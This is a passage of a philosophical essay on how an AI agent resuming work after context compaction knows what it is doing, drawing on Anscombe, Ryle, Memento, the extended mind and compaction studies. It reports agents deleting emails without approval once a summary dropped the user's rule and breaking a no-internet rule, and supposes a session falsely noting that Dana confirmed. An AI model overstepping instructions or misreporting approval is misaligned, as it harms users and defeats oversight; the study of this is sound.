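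Hinchman's account of intention explains why the agent might follow the entry. He thinks a person who carries out an intention trusts the earlier self who formed it, much as she might trust a friend's advice. That trust is reasonable if the earlier self was trustworthy and she has no evidence to the contrary. So the agent could start on batch 23 without reconsidering the whole move.

But trusting advice isn't the same as knowing what you are doing. If you take the coast road on a friend's advice, the advice explains why you chose it, but your knowledge that you are taking it comes from your own decision. Likewise, the agent's trust in its list could explain why it starts copying without explaining how it knows that it is copying.

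Even an entry that reads "the move is in progress" can't fully settle what the agent is doing now. From the entry, the agent can learn that it was moving the records when it wrote the note, but whether it is still moving them depends partly on what it decides after reading. Similarly, a day nurse can learn from the night nurse's chart that a patient has started a course of antibiotics, but not whether she herself will continue it.

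The rule about Dana is the part of the list that best fits the idea of testimony. The agent can't decide for itself what the shop asked for, and neither database contains the answer. The agent can know about the shop's condition only because somebody wrote it down.

The agent also needs to know who set the rule, because not everybody at the shop can change it. OpenClaw's compaction prompt, as Min and Chen reproduce it, tells the compressor to keep track of who gave each instruction and never to attribute it to somebody else. The agent's list records that Dana must confirm, but not who decided this. If somebody at the shop wrote that the agent could ignore the rule, the agent couldn't tell from its list whether that person had the authority to allow it.

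### Nobody to ask

The session that wrote the agent's list has ended, so the agent can't ask it what a tick meant or how carefully it checked. The list can still be testimony, since historians learn a great deal from the letters of people who have died. But an assurance loses much of its usefulness when its source can't be questioned. Someone who passes on a friend's claim can usually refer doubters to the friend, but if Dana asks how the agent knows that batch 6 arrived, the agent can't refer her to anyone, and she will hold it responsible for the answer.

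The agent may be able to consult a fuller record instead. By default, Hermes archives the original conversation when it compacts, and the agent can search the archive later. When a compaction removes a set of instructions the agent had loaded, Hermes also leaves a marker with a direction to reload them before relying on them. Codex, in the version that sam-saffron-jarvis describes, keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages. If the owner's explanation is among them, the agent can read it instead of relying on the compressor's version.

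A second summary is a poor substitute for the original record. In Hermes, the compressor usually updates the previous summary instead of starting again. Suppose that one summary contains the false claim that the agent counted the rows of batch 6, and the next repeats it. The two agree, but the later summary would contain the claim whether or not it was true. If S₁ and S₂ stand for the claim's appearing in the first and second summaries, and p for its being true, then

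P(S₂ | S₁ and p) = P(S₂ | S₁ and not p)

so reading the second summary after the first should leave the agent's confidence in p unchanged. The equation fails only if the compressor had another way of checking, such as a new row count.

Repetition can make an entry look better supported. Min and Chen found that 29.2% of entries had no source at the first compaction, 16.6% at the second and 12.6% from the third onwards. They attribute the fall to counting the previous summary as a source. This is reasonable for an account number that a tool returned earlier, but a decision that the compressor made up also gains a source once the next summary repeats it. A first summary contains about four unsupported decisions and to-dos, and roughly one of them would gain a source at the second compaction only because the compressor had copied it, unless a program like Min and Chen's had already deleted it.

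The agent is in a similar position if it checks its list against a progress report that it wrote from the same list. The report will show 22 batches as copied because the list does. The agent has to look in the new database to find out that only 21 arrived.

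## Is the agent observing its own traces?

The agent has no better way to check its ticks than to count the batches in the new database, which anybody with access can do. On the observational view, the agent learns about the rest of its project in the same way. It opens files, runs tests, reads the version history and works out from them what somebody was doing. Having done the work itself gives the agent no advantage, because after the reset it remembers no more of it than a contractor who started this morning.

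An agent that had lost its list could still learn a lot this way. If the new database records when each order arrived, the agent could see that the orders arrived a month at a time, in sequence, with one month missing, and conclude that somebody has been copying the shop's orders and hasn't finished. Reading the list is quicker, and Anthropic recommends progress files partly so that a new session doesn't have to explore the code again. But on the observational view the list is just another trace, and the agent should trust it only as far as it matches the others.

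### Learning about yourself from the outside

The view goes back to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) rejects the idea that people have privileged access to their own minds, whether through automatic awareness of each thought as it occurs or through introspection. He thinks we find out about ourselves much as we find out about others. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy, ambitious and witty by following his work, noticing his excuses and comparing him with other pupils. Ryle writes that it would make no important difference if the teacher were that pupil. He would hear more of the excuses, including the unspoken ones, but would find it harder to be neutral.

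If he is right, an agent that reads its version history to learn what it has been doing isn't in a strange position, since people study their own behaviour all the time.

But Ryle didn't think that people learn everything about themselves by watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* points out that he recognises another sense of "know", for what a person is thinking, feeling or doing at the moment. For Ryle, someone in the middle of a task knows what he is doing if he is ready to take the next step when it comes and, if interrupted, to say what he would have done next. He compares this with a gardener who spends the afternoon expecting rain. The gardener doesn't keep telling himself that it will rain, but he leaves the watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy.

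Ryle also considers whether people keep track of a long task by consulting a plan from time to time. He objects that this can't explain how they know what to do between consultations, which item to look up, or whether what they are doing fits the plan.

The agent can tell from its ticks which item to look up, which answers part of this objection. But suppose the copy of batch 23 stops halfway with an error. No entry covers this, and the agent has to realise that it should delete the partial copy before trying again, or the new database may end up with duplicates. It can check the databases to see which records arrived, but it will only see a problem to solve if it is already trying to get the whole batch across.

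Ryle still insists that knowing what you are doing differs only in degree from knowing what somebody else is doing. A listener follows a lecture in almost the same way as the lecturer, but is surprised more often. Surprise also decreases with familiarity, so a wife is less surprised by what her husband says than she was when they were engaged. By that standard, an agent that has just read its list is like a listener who came in halfway through the lecture, and it should become more like the lecturer as it works.

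### Predicting and deciding

The standard objection to the observational view is that an observer can only predict what the agent will do next, whereas the agent has to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Decision and Prediction*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, but the first relies on ordinary evidence, such as her opponent's record, while the second has a reason for losing, such as a bribe. Anscombe likewise distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how the speaker would justify them.

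The agent could predict from the traces in the new database that somebody will copy batch 23 next, because the earlier months were copied in order. That prediction would be just as reasonable if another agent were doing the copying, and then this agent could wait. But here this agent is doing the copying, so if it waits, nobody will copy anything and the prediction will be false.

When a language model gives a high probability to the command for batch 23 and so writes it, that probability is part of how the model produces the command. It isn't a forecast that the agent has made about itself from evidence, any more than activity in a person's brain is a forecast of what her hand will do. This answers a defender of the observational view who might say that predicting and deciding are the same for a language model. The defender might argue that models first learn by predicting the next piece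 of text, and that the model's prediction comes true because the software runs the command it writes.

Hieronymi doubts that predicting and deciding require two different "standpoints", and suspects that this metaphor causes more confusion than it removes. If she is right, then despite the objection, the agent can remain an observer while using what it finds to decide what to do. The fact that batch 23 isn't in the new database is evidence of how far the work has got, and it is also a reason to copy the batch if the agent has a project that makes the missing batch matter.

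### How far looking can replace remembering

If agents can recover their projects by looking, clearing their context more often should do little harm to their work. Salle and colleagues tested this in a single open-source agent framework, OpenCode, with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All four now have successors.

The agents worked on three benchmarks:

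- In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. The test used three of the benchmark's 20 papers.
- In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The main test used two file managers.
- In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a given test. Salle and colleagues used six combinations of model and test.

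They ran each task twice in each setting and set compaction to start at context lengths between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At the highest, no model averaged more than two.

Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window is 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. On ProgramBench, where nearly everything about the state of the work is in the files, even this model did about equally well at every setting. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to be conclusive, and Gemini compacted too rarely for its scores to be informative.

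Salle and colleagues also compared five methods of compaction. In the simplest, the agent summarises its own work. The other four each make one change: clearing old tool outputs, saving the full history to a file that the agent can open later, deleting the model's older reasoning before the summary, or having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None of the four did better than the simplest method. On PaperBench, deleting the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using the smaller model, but neither change made a clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score.

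The saved history is a complete trace of the agent's past, so it should have been the most useful of these to an observer. But on PaperBench it made little difference to the two models with large windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Perhaps the agents seldom needed the file, or they didn't open it when they should have. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

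These results fit the observational view well, at least for progress. An agent that loses its working text 15 times in one job and does no worse must be getting what it needs from somewhere else. But every method left the agent with a summary as well as its files, so the study doesn't show how it would do with the files alone.

### Three rules against cheating

Each ProgramBench task has three rules: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only once, in the user's first message, so the agent keeps them after a compaction only if the compressor restates them. The compressor is explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist.

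For this analysis, Salle and colleagues added a third task to the two file managers and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every summary for the three rules. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. A person checked 110 summaries and disagreed with the model on 21 verdicts. In 16 of these, the model had counted a rule as present and the person hadn't, so the true averages may be somewhat higher.

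Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to each summary building on the last, so a dropped rule doesn't come back. But part of the rise may come from differences between the models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often at the lower settings, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries.

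It is less clear that losing a rule leads an agent to break it. In runs that had kept to the rules until the first compaction, agents broke a rule missing from the latest summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), where a case is one rule after one compaction. The difference could easily be due to chance, and all 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12 runs, and in ten of them it did so before any compaction. Salle and colleagues therefore don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

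### What users ask for

Salle and colleagues studied 44 real programming sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people steered an agent as it worked. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force at the time of a compaction, and another call to the model judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone.

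With a stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the gap between kinds of instruction was the same. The groups are small (96 descriptions of what to build and 39 instructions on how to work), but the difference is too large for a few odd sessions to explain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They studied "side constraints", user instructions that restrict how the agent may carry out a task without changing its goal. In their main test, they added one of 15 such constraints to the first user message of a long conversation, compacted the conversation, and had a model judge whether the constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived.

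This average covers very different methods. The table gives the share of constraints that survived, averaged from their detailed results.

| How the conversation was shortened | Work with tools | Long research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting text, with no summary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by an open model | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 62% | 18% |

The conversations were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. Wang and colleagues made many of them by joining separate conversations, with an average of 128 in each chat. A compressor might reasonably treat an instruction at the start of such a chat as expired, but constraints also disappeared from unbroken research sessions. In another test, which used 126 constraints from people's requests to programmers on GitHub, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

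The 17% in this study and the 81% in SWE-chat are compatible, because the SWE-chat figure comes from real Claude Code sessions and includes descriptions of what to build, which summaries rarely lose.

Chance also affects which details survive in a summary. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise the same history ten times each. The summaries differed on every run, and differed more as the history grew. When the history reached around 96,000 tokens, a summary was about 3% as long as the original. By contrast, if the agent counts the batches in the new database ten times, it will find 21 each time.

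### The inbox

Wang and colleagues also tested a rule much like the one about Dana. A user asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had tools to list, read and delete emails. After about 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the conversation and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

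Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. According to the published figures, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it kept it (8%). The sessions aren't fully independent, since they came from 20 random starts with five wordings of "continue", but the difference is still strong evidence that the missing rule mattered here. The tests by Salle and colleagues couldn't establish that.

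The inbox itself would not have helped the agent. The emails were all still there, but they would also have been there if the user had asked the agent to delete the spam and it had not yet done so.

### Why a rule leaves nothing to find

The main weakness of the observational view is that obeying a rule against doing something leaves no trace for the agent to observe. Copying a batch, by contrast, changes the new database, so the agent can discover later that somebody copied it.

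The point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose the agent has lost its list and wants to know whether the shop is moving to the new database or only making a backup. If E is everything it can observe, then

P(move | E) / P(backup | E) = [P(E | move) / P(E | backup)] × [P(move) / P(backup)]

The last fraction is how likely a move was compared with a backup before the agent looked. The fraction in square brackets before it measures what the agent learns by looking. A half-built system can fit several projects, and here somebody making a backup would have copied the same 21 batches in the same order. The bracketed fraction is therefore 1, and the agent has learned nothing about whether the project is a move or a backup.

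The same is true of the rule about Dana. The agent can see that customers' orders still go to the old database, but with 15 batches missing, nobody would have switched the traffic yet even without the rule. The delay would be evidence of a rule only if all 36 batches had been in place for a week and the traffic still hadn't moved. That evidence would come too late, because an agent that didn't know the rule would have switched the traffic as soon as the copying was finished.

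Some work leaves no trace, such as a row count that found nothing wrong, though the agent can usually repeat a check like that. Some intentions do leave traces. If the new database has an empty table for gift cards, somebody probably meant to add gift cards. A partly built feature shows some of what the user asked for, which may be part of why descriptions of what to build are safer than rules.

Studies of summaries show that the model that writes the summary tends to leave out the instructions that the files can't supply. It can see the whole conversation, including the rules, so it could make up for what the files lack by recording the rules first. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue, and that rules are needed "only to continue correctly".

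A wrong tick and a missing rule therefore call for different precautions. The agent can catch the wrong tick by counting the batches, even if it doesn't suspect an error. But if the rule about Dana had vanished from the list, the agent would find no sign in either database that the rule had ever existed.

### A written rule is also a trace

A defender of the observational view can answer that the rule about Dana has left a trace, the line in the agent's list. The agent finds this line by opening a file, just as it finds the batches by querying a database. If rules get lost, the agent should write them down more carefully, and then observation will work for them too.

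This remedy works well in tests. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint into a separate list, which the software then added after the summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in all three kinds of conversation. Asked to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it, the agent chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with only the summary. But the test constraints were easy to spot because each began with "For the rest of this session". A remark like "Dana will want to look at it first" would be harder to recognise as a rule.

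The written rule even worked better than keeping the complete conversation in the agent's context window. With that conversation available and the constraint at its start, the agent chose correctly only 59% to 71% of the time. This is further evidence that an agent can have a rule in its context and still not act on it.

But the reply concedes a lot. The batches are in the new database whether or not anybody kept notes, while the rule is in the files only because somebody wrote it down. The agent can't learn the rule by examining the line as it would examine a log for signs of what happened. It has to rely on the line as testimony about what the shop wanted. Rereading the file would confirm that the line is there, but not that the shop ever said it.

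Knowing about a rule is also different from being bound by it. Suppose a note on a kitchen door reads "Don't let the cat out until Anna is home." A burglar who reads it learns the rule as well as the house-sitter does, but the house-sitter keeps the door shut because looking after the house is her job. Similarly, an agent could read that nobody should switch the traffic before Dana confirms, and know this as a fact about the shop without taking it as a reason to wait.

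## What do the amnesiac in Memento and Otto's notebook show?

Leonard Shelby, in Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), treats his notes much as the house-sitter treats the note on the kitchen door. He normally follows instructions he finds in his own handwriting. A blow to the head has left him unable to form lasting memories, though he remembers his life before it. He believes that a man he knows only as John G killed his wife and got away, and he intends to find and kill him. He keeps track of the search with notes, captioned instant photographs, and tattoos for the most important facts.

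Nolan shows much of the story backwards, one scene at a time. This puts viewers in Leonard's position, because they don't know what led up to the scene they are watching, as Andrew Kania explains in his *Introduction* (2009) to a volume of philosophers' essays on the film. Kania's *Memento* (2009) estimates that Leonard loses track of what is happening about every fifteen minutes, sometimes in the middle of doing something.

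### Chasing or being chased

In one scene, Leonard notices he is running and doesn't know why. In the dialogue quoted on IMDb, he says, "OK, so what am I doing?" He sees another man, Dodd, also running and decides, "Oh, I'm chasing this guy." When Dodd shoots at him, Leonard corrects himself, saying, "No... he's chasing me."

Leonard knows that he is running, but he can no longer answer Anscombe's question "Why?", so he guesses from what he can see, as a passer-by would. When the guess is wrong, the mistake is in the guess, not in his running. "I'm chasing this guy" was a report, like the detective's list, rather than an expression of intention.

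Leonard's corrected answer, that Dodd is chasing him, is about what Dodd is doing, and nobody can know that about another person just by intending something. But once Leonard sees the danger, he intends to get away, and from then on he knows in the ordinary, practical way that he is running from Dodd. He hasn't recovered any memories; he has observed his situation and decided what to do.

An agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose that after the reset it finds a copy of batch 23 under way and concludes that it is doing the copying, when an engineer at the shop started the copy by hand. The agent is right that somebody is copying batch 23, but it has inferred its own role from evidence that fits the engineer equally well.

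### A forgotten ambush

Leonard escapes in his car, where, according to TCM's synopsis, he finds a note with Dodd's name and motel room number. He drives to the motel and hides in Dodd's bathroom to surprise him, but then forgets why he is there. He finds himself beside a bottle of Scotch and takes a shower. When Dodd comes in, they fight.

The note gave Leonard an address. After reading it, he decided to lie in wait, but he didn't write that down. He couldn't work out his plan from the bathroom, because it would have looked the same if he had come in to wash.

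The agent's list could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent pauses the shop's nightly clean-up job so that the job can't delete rows during a long copy, but the reset comes before the agent notes this. It later finds the job stopped, assumes this is a fault, and restarts the job. Every entry on the list may be correct, but none records what the agent intended by pausing the job.

After the fight, Leonard photographs Dodd and writes on the back, "Get Rid of Him--Ask Natalie". This note is better because it names somebody who can explain it. Grünbaum, who uses Leonard to argue that notes can't replace memory for commitments, thinks Leonard reads his notes like an alien message in a bottle and must struggle even with the pronouns. Here the photograph shows who "him" is, but "get rid of" could mean killing Dodd or driving him out of town. When Leonard's companion Teddy arrives, the two decide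 to drive Dodd out of town. Afterwards, Leonard goes to ask Natalie about it.

### "Fact 6"

Near the end of the film, but early in the story, Leonard kills a drug dealer called Jimmy, believing he is John G. Teddy, a policeman or former policeman, set this up for his own profit. When Leonard confronts him, Teddy says Leonard killed the real John G long ago. Leonard then burns the photographs of himself and Jimmy, writes "DON'T BELIEVE HIS LIES" on the photograph of Teddy, and writes out a new tattoo, "FACT 6", followed by Teddy's licence plate number. He knows he will forget why he wrote it. On the third day of the story, he concludes from his evidence that Teddy is John G, and shoots him.

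The number on the tattoo is correct, but Leonard will falsely infer from it that his wife's killer owns the car. The entry looks like an item on the detective's list but functions like one on the shopper's, because it leads Leonard to kill Teddy even though it contains no instruction to do so.

When Leonard pulls the trigger, he has practical knowledge that he is shooting Teddy. He would also say that he is avenging his wife, but he can't know that, because Teddy didn't kill her. The false clue has spoiled only his knowledge of what the action is for. He does exactly what his earlier self wanted, but he isn't carrying out his earlier plan as a person normally does, because he doesn't share his earlier self's reason for wanting Teddy dead. He resembles an accomplice who was tricked into helping. In an essay in Kania's volume, Richard Hanley asks whether "Leonard" names a single person or a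 series of "partial persons" in one body; if there is a series, one of them has deceived another.

An agent's notes could mislead it in the same way. A session might write "Dana has confirmed" when she hadn't, so that the next session would finish the job. The next session would then switch the live traffic, believing it was following the shop's rule.

### Otto's notebook

In *Memento*, a character shouts at Leonard that he doesn't know anything, since in ten minutes he won't even know they had this conversation. Leonard thinks he does learn things, through his photographs and tattoos. Clark agrees with him in *Memento's Revenge*, arguing that under a few conditions the notes and tattoos can be part of what Leonard knows and believes, even while he isn't looking at them.

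The argument comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

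Clark and Chalmers base this on the principle that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens inside the head, we should count it as thinking wherever it happens. Their example is the computer game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often rotate a shape by pressing a button to find out whether it fits. Rotating it this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including the button press, whereas rotating it in imagination takes about 1,000. If a brain implant did the same rotation, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button.

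Clark and Chalmers think Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks up the address, because he uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. The usual objection is that until he reads the address, he believes only that it is in his notebook. But we could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her that way because the extra step explains nothing, and Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto.

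Clark thinks that Otto's reading of his notebook is closer to introspection than to perception, because the information moves from one part of his mind to another. If the agent's list is like Otto's notebook, the same is true when the agent reads "copy batch 23", and it is neither accepting testimony nor observing a trace. The agent would also still have its project while its context window is empty, as a novelist still has hers while she sleeps.

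But a sleeping novelist still exists to have the plans, whereas between an agent's sessions there may be only a file on a disk and a model doing other people's work. Clark and Chalmers describe a person and a notebook working together, and it isn't clear that they would extend their argument to the notebook without the person.

### Four conditions

Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything a person can look up is part of her mind. They name four features of Otto's case:

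- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and Clark leaves it out of his later list. By that list, a book on your shelf at home isn't part of your mind. A search engine on your phone isn't either, because you don't automatically trust what you find with it.

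The table applies the conditions to Leonard's tattoo and to some of the notes an agent might have.

| | Regularly consulted | Easy to get at | Accepted on reading | Accepted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leonard's "Fact 6" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent's list | Yes, if its instructions require it | Yes | Usually | Yes, even the false tick |
| A compaction summary | Always in the working text | Yes | Usually | Not the entries that the compressor made up |
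| An archived log | Only if the agent thinks of opening it | With a search | Probably | In part, as it also holds abandoned plans |

"Fact 6" shows why the past matters. Without the last condition, we would have to say that Leonard believed his wife's killer drove that car as soon as the clue was tattooed on his thigh, which is hard to accept because he had invented it minutes before. The condition implies that he acquires the belief only later, by reading the tattoo as anyone else would. A to-do that the compressor made up, such as "Verify and report the resulting transaction", is similar if the agent had never decided on it. Even if the compressor runs on the agent's own model, producing an entry isn't the same as accepting it.

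Clark applies the condition about accepting what one reads to Otto, saying that the notebook would stop being part of his mind if he became suspicious and felt he had to check his entries. By that standard, an agent's ticks are not part of its mind if it counts the batches before relying on them. The agent is still right to count, because one of the ticks is false. The rule about Dana is a better candidate for being part of the agent's mind, since the agent has nowhere to check it and simply follows it. The rule could still be wrong, because Clark and Chalmers's conditions are about whether a note works as a belief, and beliefs can be false.

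In Kania's volume, Joseph Levine argues that the extended mind isn't the best explanation of why Leonard's system fails. He prefers to see the mind as a central processor with specialised modules isolated from one another. He and Clark may be asking different questions, since a note could play the role of a belief in Leonard's life and still serve him much worse than a memory would.

### Clive Wearing's diary

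The British musician Clive Wearing is a real case of someone who read his own notes without accepting them. In 1985, a brain infection left him unable to hold on to new experiences for more than moments. In his diary, he wrote over and over that he had just woken up, and he crossed out earlier entries where he had written the same thing. He could recognise the handwriting as his own, but he didn't accept that he had been awake when he wrote the entries.

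Wearing could consult his diary as easily as Otto could consult his notebook. But each time he looked, he had the vivid impression that he had only just become conscious, and he trusted this impression more than the page. An agent could similarly treat the start of its context window as the start of its work. After a reset, its context contains no copy commands, so it might conclude that it hasn't copied anything and that the ticks on its list are somebody else's or a mistake. Telling the agent that it wrote the list might not help, because Wearing knew whose handwriting was in the diary and still trusted his impression more.

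Leonard has a settled understanding that he forgets, which Wearing lacked. In his review *Memento* (2001), Roger Ebert quotes two filmgoers who asked how Leonard can know this if his last memory is of his wife dying. Ebert suspects a hole in the plot. The film offers a partial answer. Leonard has a tattoo reminding him to remember Sammy Jankis, a man with the same condition, and he says he can still learn by conditioning, through repetition and habit. The agent gets this understanding from its standing instructions, which state that its context may have been cleared and that it should look at its notes first. So it has to accept at least one text before it can make good use of the others.

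### Who else can read it?

Brie Gertler accepts much of Clark and Chalmers's argument but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Narrow Mind*, she imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The twins share a notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it also holds Ingo's, and Ingo can learn what Otto believes the same way Otto does, by reading it. But people are supposed to have a way of knowing their own minds that nobody else can use.

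Gertler uses a variation of the case to challenge the idea that Otto has the advantage of knowing that the notebook is his. Somebody replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that puts the museum on 51st Street. If Otto consults the copy to find out what he has believed all along, he gets the wrong answer. So when he uses a notebook to find out what he believes, he has to assume that it is the one that guides his life, and Ingo has to assume the same thing about Otto.

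In *Overextending the mind?* (2007), Gertler argues that neither Otto's notebook nor Inga's stored memory is strictly part of the mind. In her view, only present thoughts and experiences are mental states, and it was a mistake to include beliefs that nobody is currently thinking. She also argues that the notebook affects what Otto does only by changing what he presently thinks. If he misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street.

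This last point fits agents well. The model chooses its next command from the text in its context window, so an entry in a file has no effect on the choice until the software loads it into that window. On Gertler's view, the agent has its project in mind only once it is working from the list, but a person also doesn't have her plans in mind in the morning until she thinks of them.

Clark and Chalmers object that this reduces a person to a bundle of passing thoughts. Gertler answers that a shared origin can unite the thoughts without being one of them, just as a factory unites the cars it makes. A person's thoughts originate in a single living body. An agent's thoughts come from a model that is also producing thoughts about thousands of other jobs, so their origin doesn't separate the thoughts about the order records from the rest, and the list would do so much better.

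Agents can also share a notebook in practice, as when a developer accidentally starts two sessions from the same list. If 22 batches are listed as having arrived, both sessions can believe this without interfering with each other. But if both read "copy batch 23" and adopt it as an intention, the new database may end up with two copies of every order in the batch. The intention requires someone to carry it out, and the entry doesn't specify which session should.

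Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, offers a way to give Otto back some special authority. He thinks that when Otto reads his notebook to find out what he believes, he is neither introspecting in the usual sense nor interpreting his own behaviour. He is following a rule, where p is any statement:

If your notebook says that p, believe that you believe that p.

The rule can't mislead Otto about what he believes, because he automatically accepts what he reads. By the time he has read that p, he believes it. With the substituted notebook, he would correctly report that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, although he didn't believe it a minute earlier. Ingo could be wrong about what Otto believes, because Ingo's reading doesn't change Otto's beliefs.

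The rule could be adapted to intentions: if your list says to do A, believe that you intend to do A. If an agent adopts each entry as it reads it, this belief will always be true, whereas Dana could read the same line and be wrong about what the agent will do. The agent's belief partly resembles practical knowledge, in which knowing something helps to make it true. But following the rule, like making up one's mind, settles only what the agent intends now, not what it intended before the reset.

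### Could the list be part of the intention?

Clark and Chalmers's argument is about beliefs. They mention extended desire only in passing, suggesting that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold part of what the customer wants. But their reasoning seems to apply to intentions too. On Bratman's theory, an intention settles what to do and guides the steps that follow. If something in the brain did this for the move to the new database, we would call it the agent's intention. The list does this, so perhaps it is part of the intention and not merely evidence of it.

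We can test this by supposing that a disk error deletes the line "copy batch 30" during the gap. Nothing else in the agent preserves its plan to copy batch 30, so the plan is lost. The agent might notice that the batch is missing and decide to copy it, but that would be a new decision. If a letter that mentions your holiday plans burns, you still have the plans, because the letter was only evidence of them. In this respect the agent's line is more like the traveller's memory of where she is going than like the letter.

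The test proves less than it seems to, because something can be indispensable to an intention without being part of it. Gertler points out that removing the pavement would also change what Otto does, and the pavement isn't part of his mind. The case for the list is stronger than the case for the pavement because the list's content matters as well as its presence. If the line read "copy batch 31", the agent would copy batch 31. But a soldier's actions also depend on the content of his sergeant's orders, and those orders aren't the soldier's intentions until he accepts them.

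Grünbaum rejects the proposal. He thinks that remembering a commitment means being committed again, so he doubts that calendars and electronic reminders are enough for a person with no inner memory of her intentions. She would have to keep reconsidering her plans, and they would be unstable.

*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* reports four online experiments in which 1,196 people had to remember intentions for a short time and could set themselves reminders. Reminders improved their performance. But these people presumably also remembered something of what they had meant to do, so the experiments don't settle Grünbaum's claim, which is about somebody who remembers nothing.

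Agents come closer to his case, and researchers can measure whether they reconsider too much. Woolford and Suzuki's agent usually dropped its plan after an ordinary summary, so by Bratman's standard that summary was a poor substitute for an intention. A list would be a much better substitute if it kept the agent copying batch after batch but still let it stop when the shop cancelled the move. The case for counting notes as part of an intention therefore depends on how an agent uses them, and may differ between two agents with identical files.

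If the list counts as part of the agent's intention, the agent resumes the move after a reset, because that part of the intention lasted through it. If not, the agent forms the intention again after each reset. Either way, its present intention is enough for it to know what it is doing now.

### How far the likeness goes

Leonard, Otto and the agent all act on notes they don't remember making, and all three can be wrong about the past and still know what they are doing now. But Leonard has several things the agent lacks.

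Leonard has one body, which gives him evidence that nobody had to write down. If he is out of breath, he has probably been running. Having one body also means that only one Leonard can ever act on a tattoo, so he doesn't face the problem of the two sessions and batch 23.

He also has decades of memories. He was an insurance investigator, and he remembers both how to question people and the life in which he learned to do it. Training similarly gives the agent a lot of skill and general knowledge, including how to copy a database. But the agent has no past with this shop, so it can't use older memories of Dana to judge how strictly she would want the rule applied.

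The agent is better off than Leonard in other respects. Until the reset, it has a nearly complete record of its commands and their results in its context window, and the software can warn it that a reset is coming. Leonard has to write things down before he forgets them. In one scene, Natalie hides every pen in her house, insults him and tells him that she is going to use him. He searches frantically for something to write with, forgets what he wanted to write, and a few minutes later believes her when she says that Dodd has beaten her up. An agent faces the same problem only if the reset comes without warning and it hasn't saved its notes, which is why Anthropic tells its models to expect a reset at any moment.

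The biggest difference is where the project comes from. According to an entry in NYU's medical humanities database, Leonard's grief stays as it was on the day his wife died. "How can I heal if I can't feel time?" he asks. The grief gives him his purpose each time he forgets, so his notes only have to supply the means, such as a name or a licence plate. Similarly, Otto already wants to see the exhibition and needs only the address.

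The agent's list has to supply both the goal and the means of reaching it. Training may have left the agent disposed to finish whatever job it finds itself with, but that disposition isn't directed at any particular job. Leonard would start looking for John G again even if he lost every photograph and tattoo, whereas an agent that lost its list and the owner's instructions would have no reason to move the shop's orders, even if it remembered how.

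## Does it matter who wrote the note?

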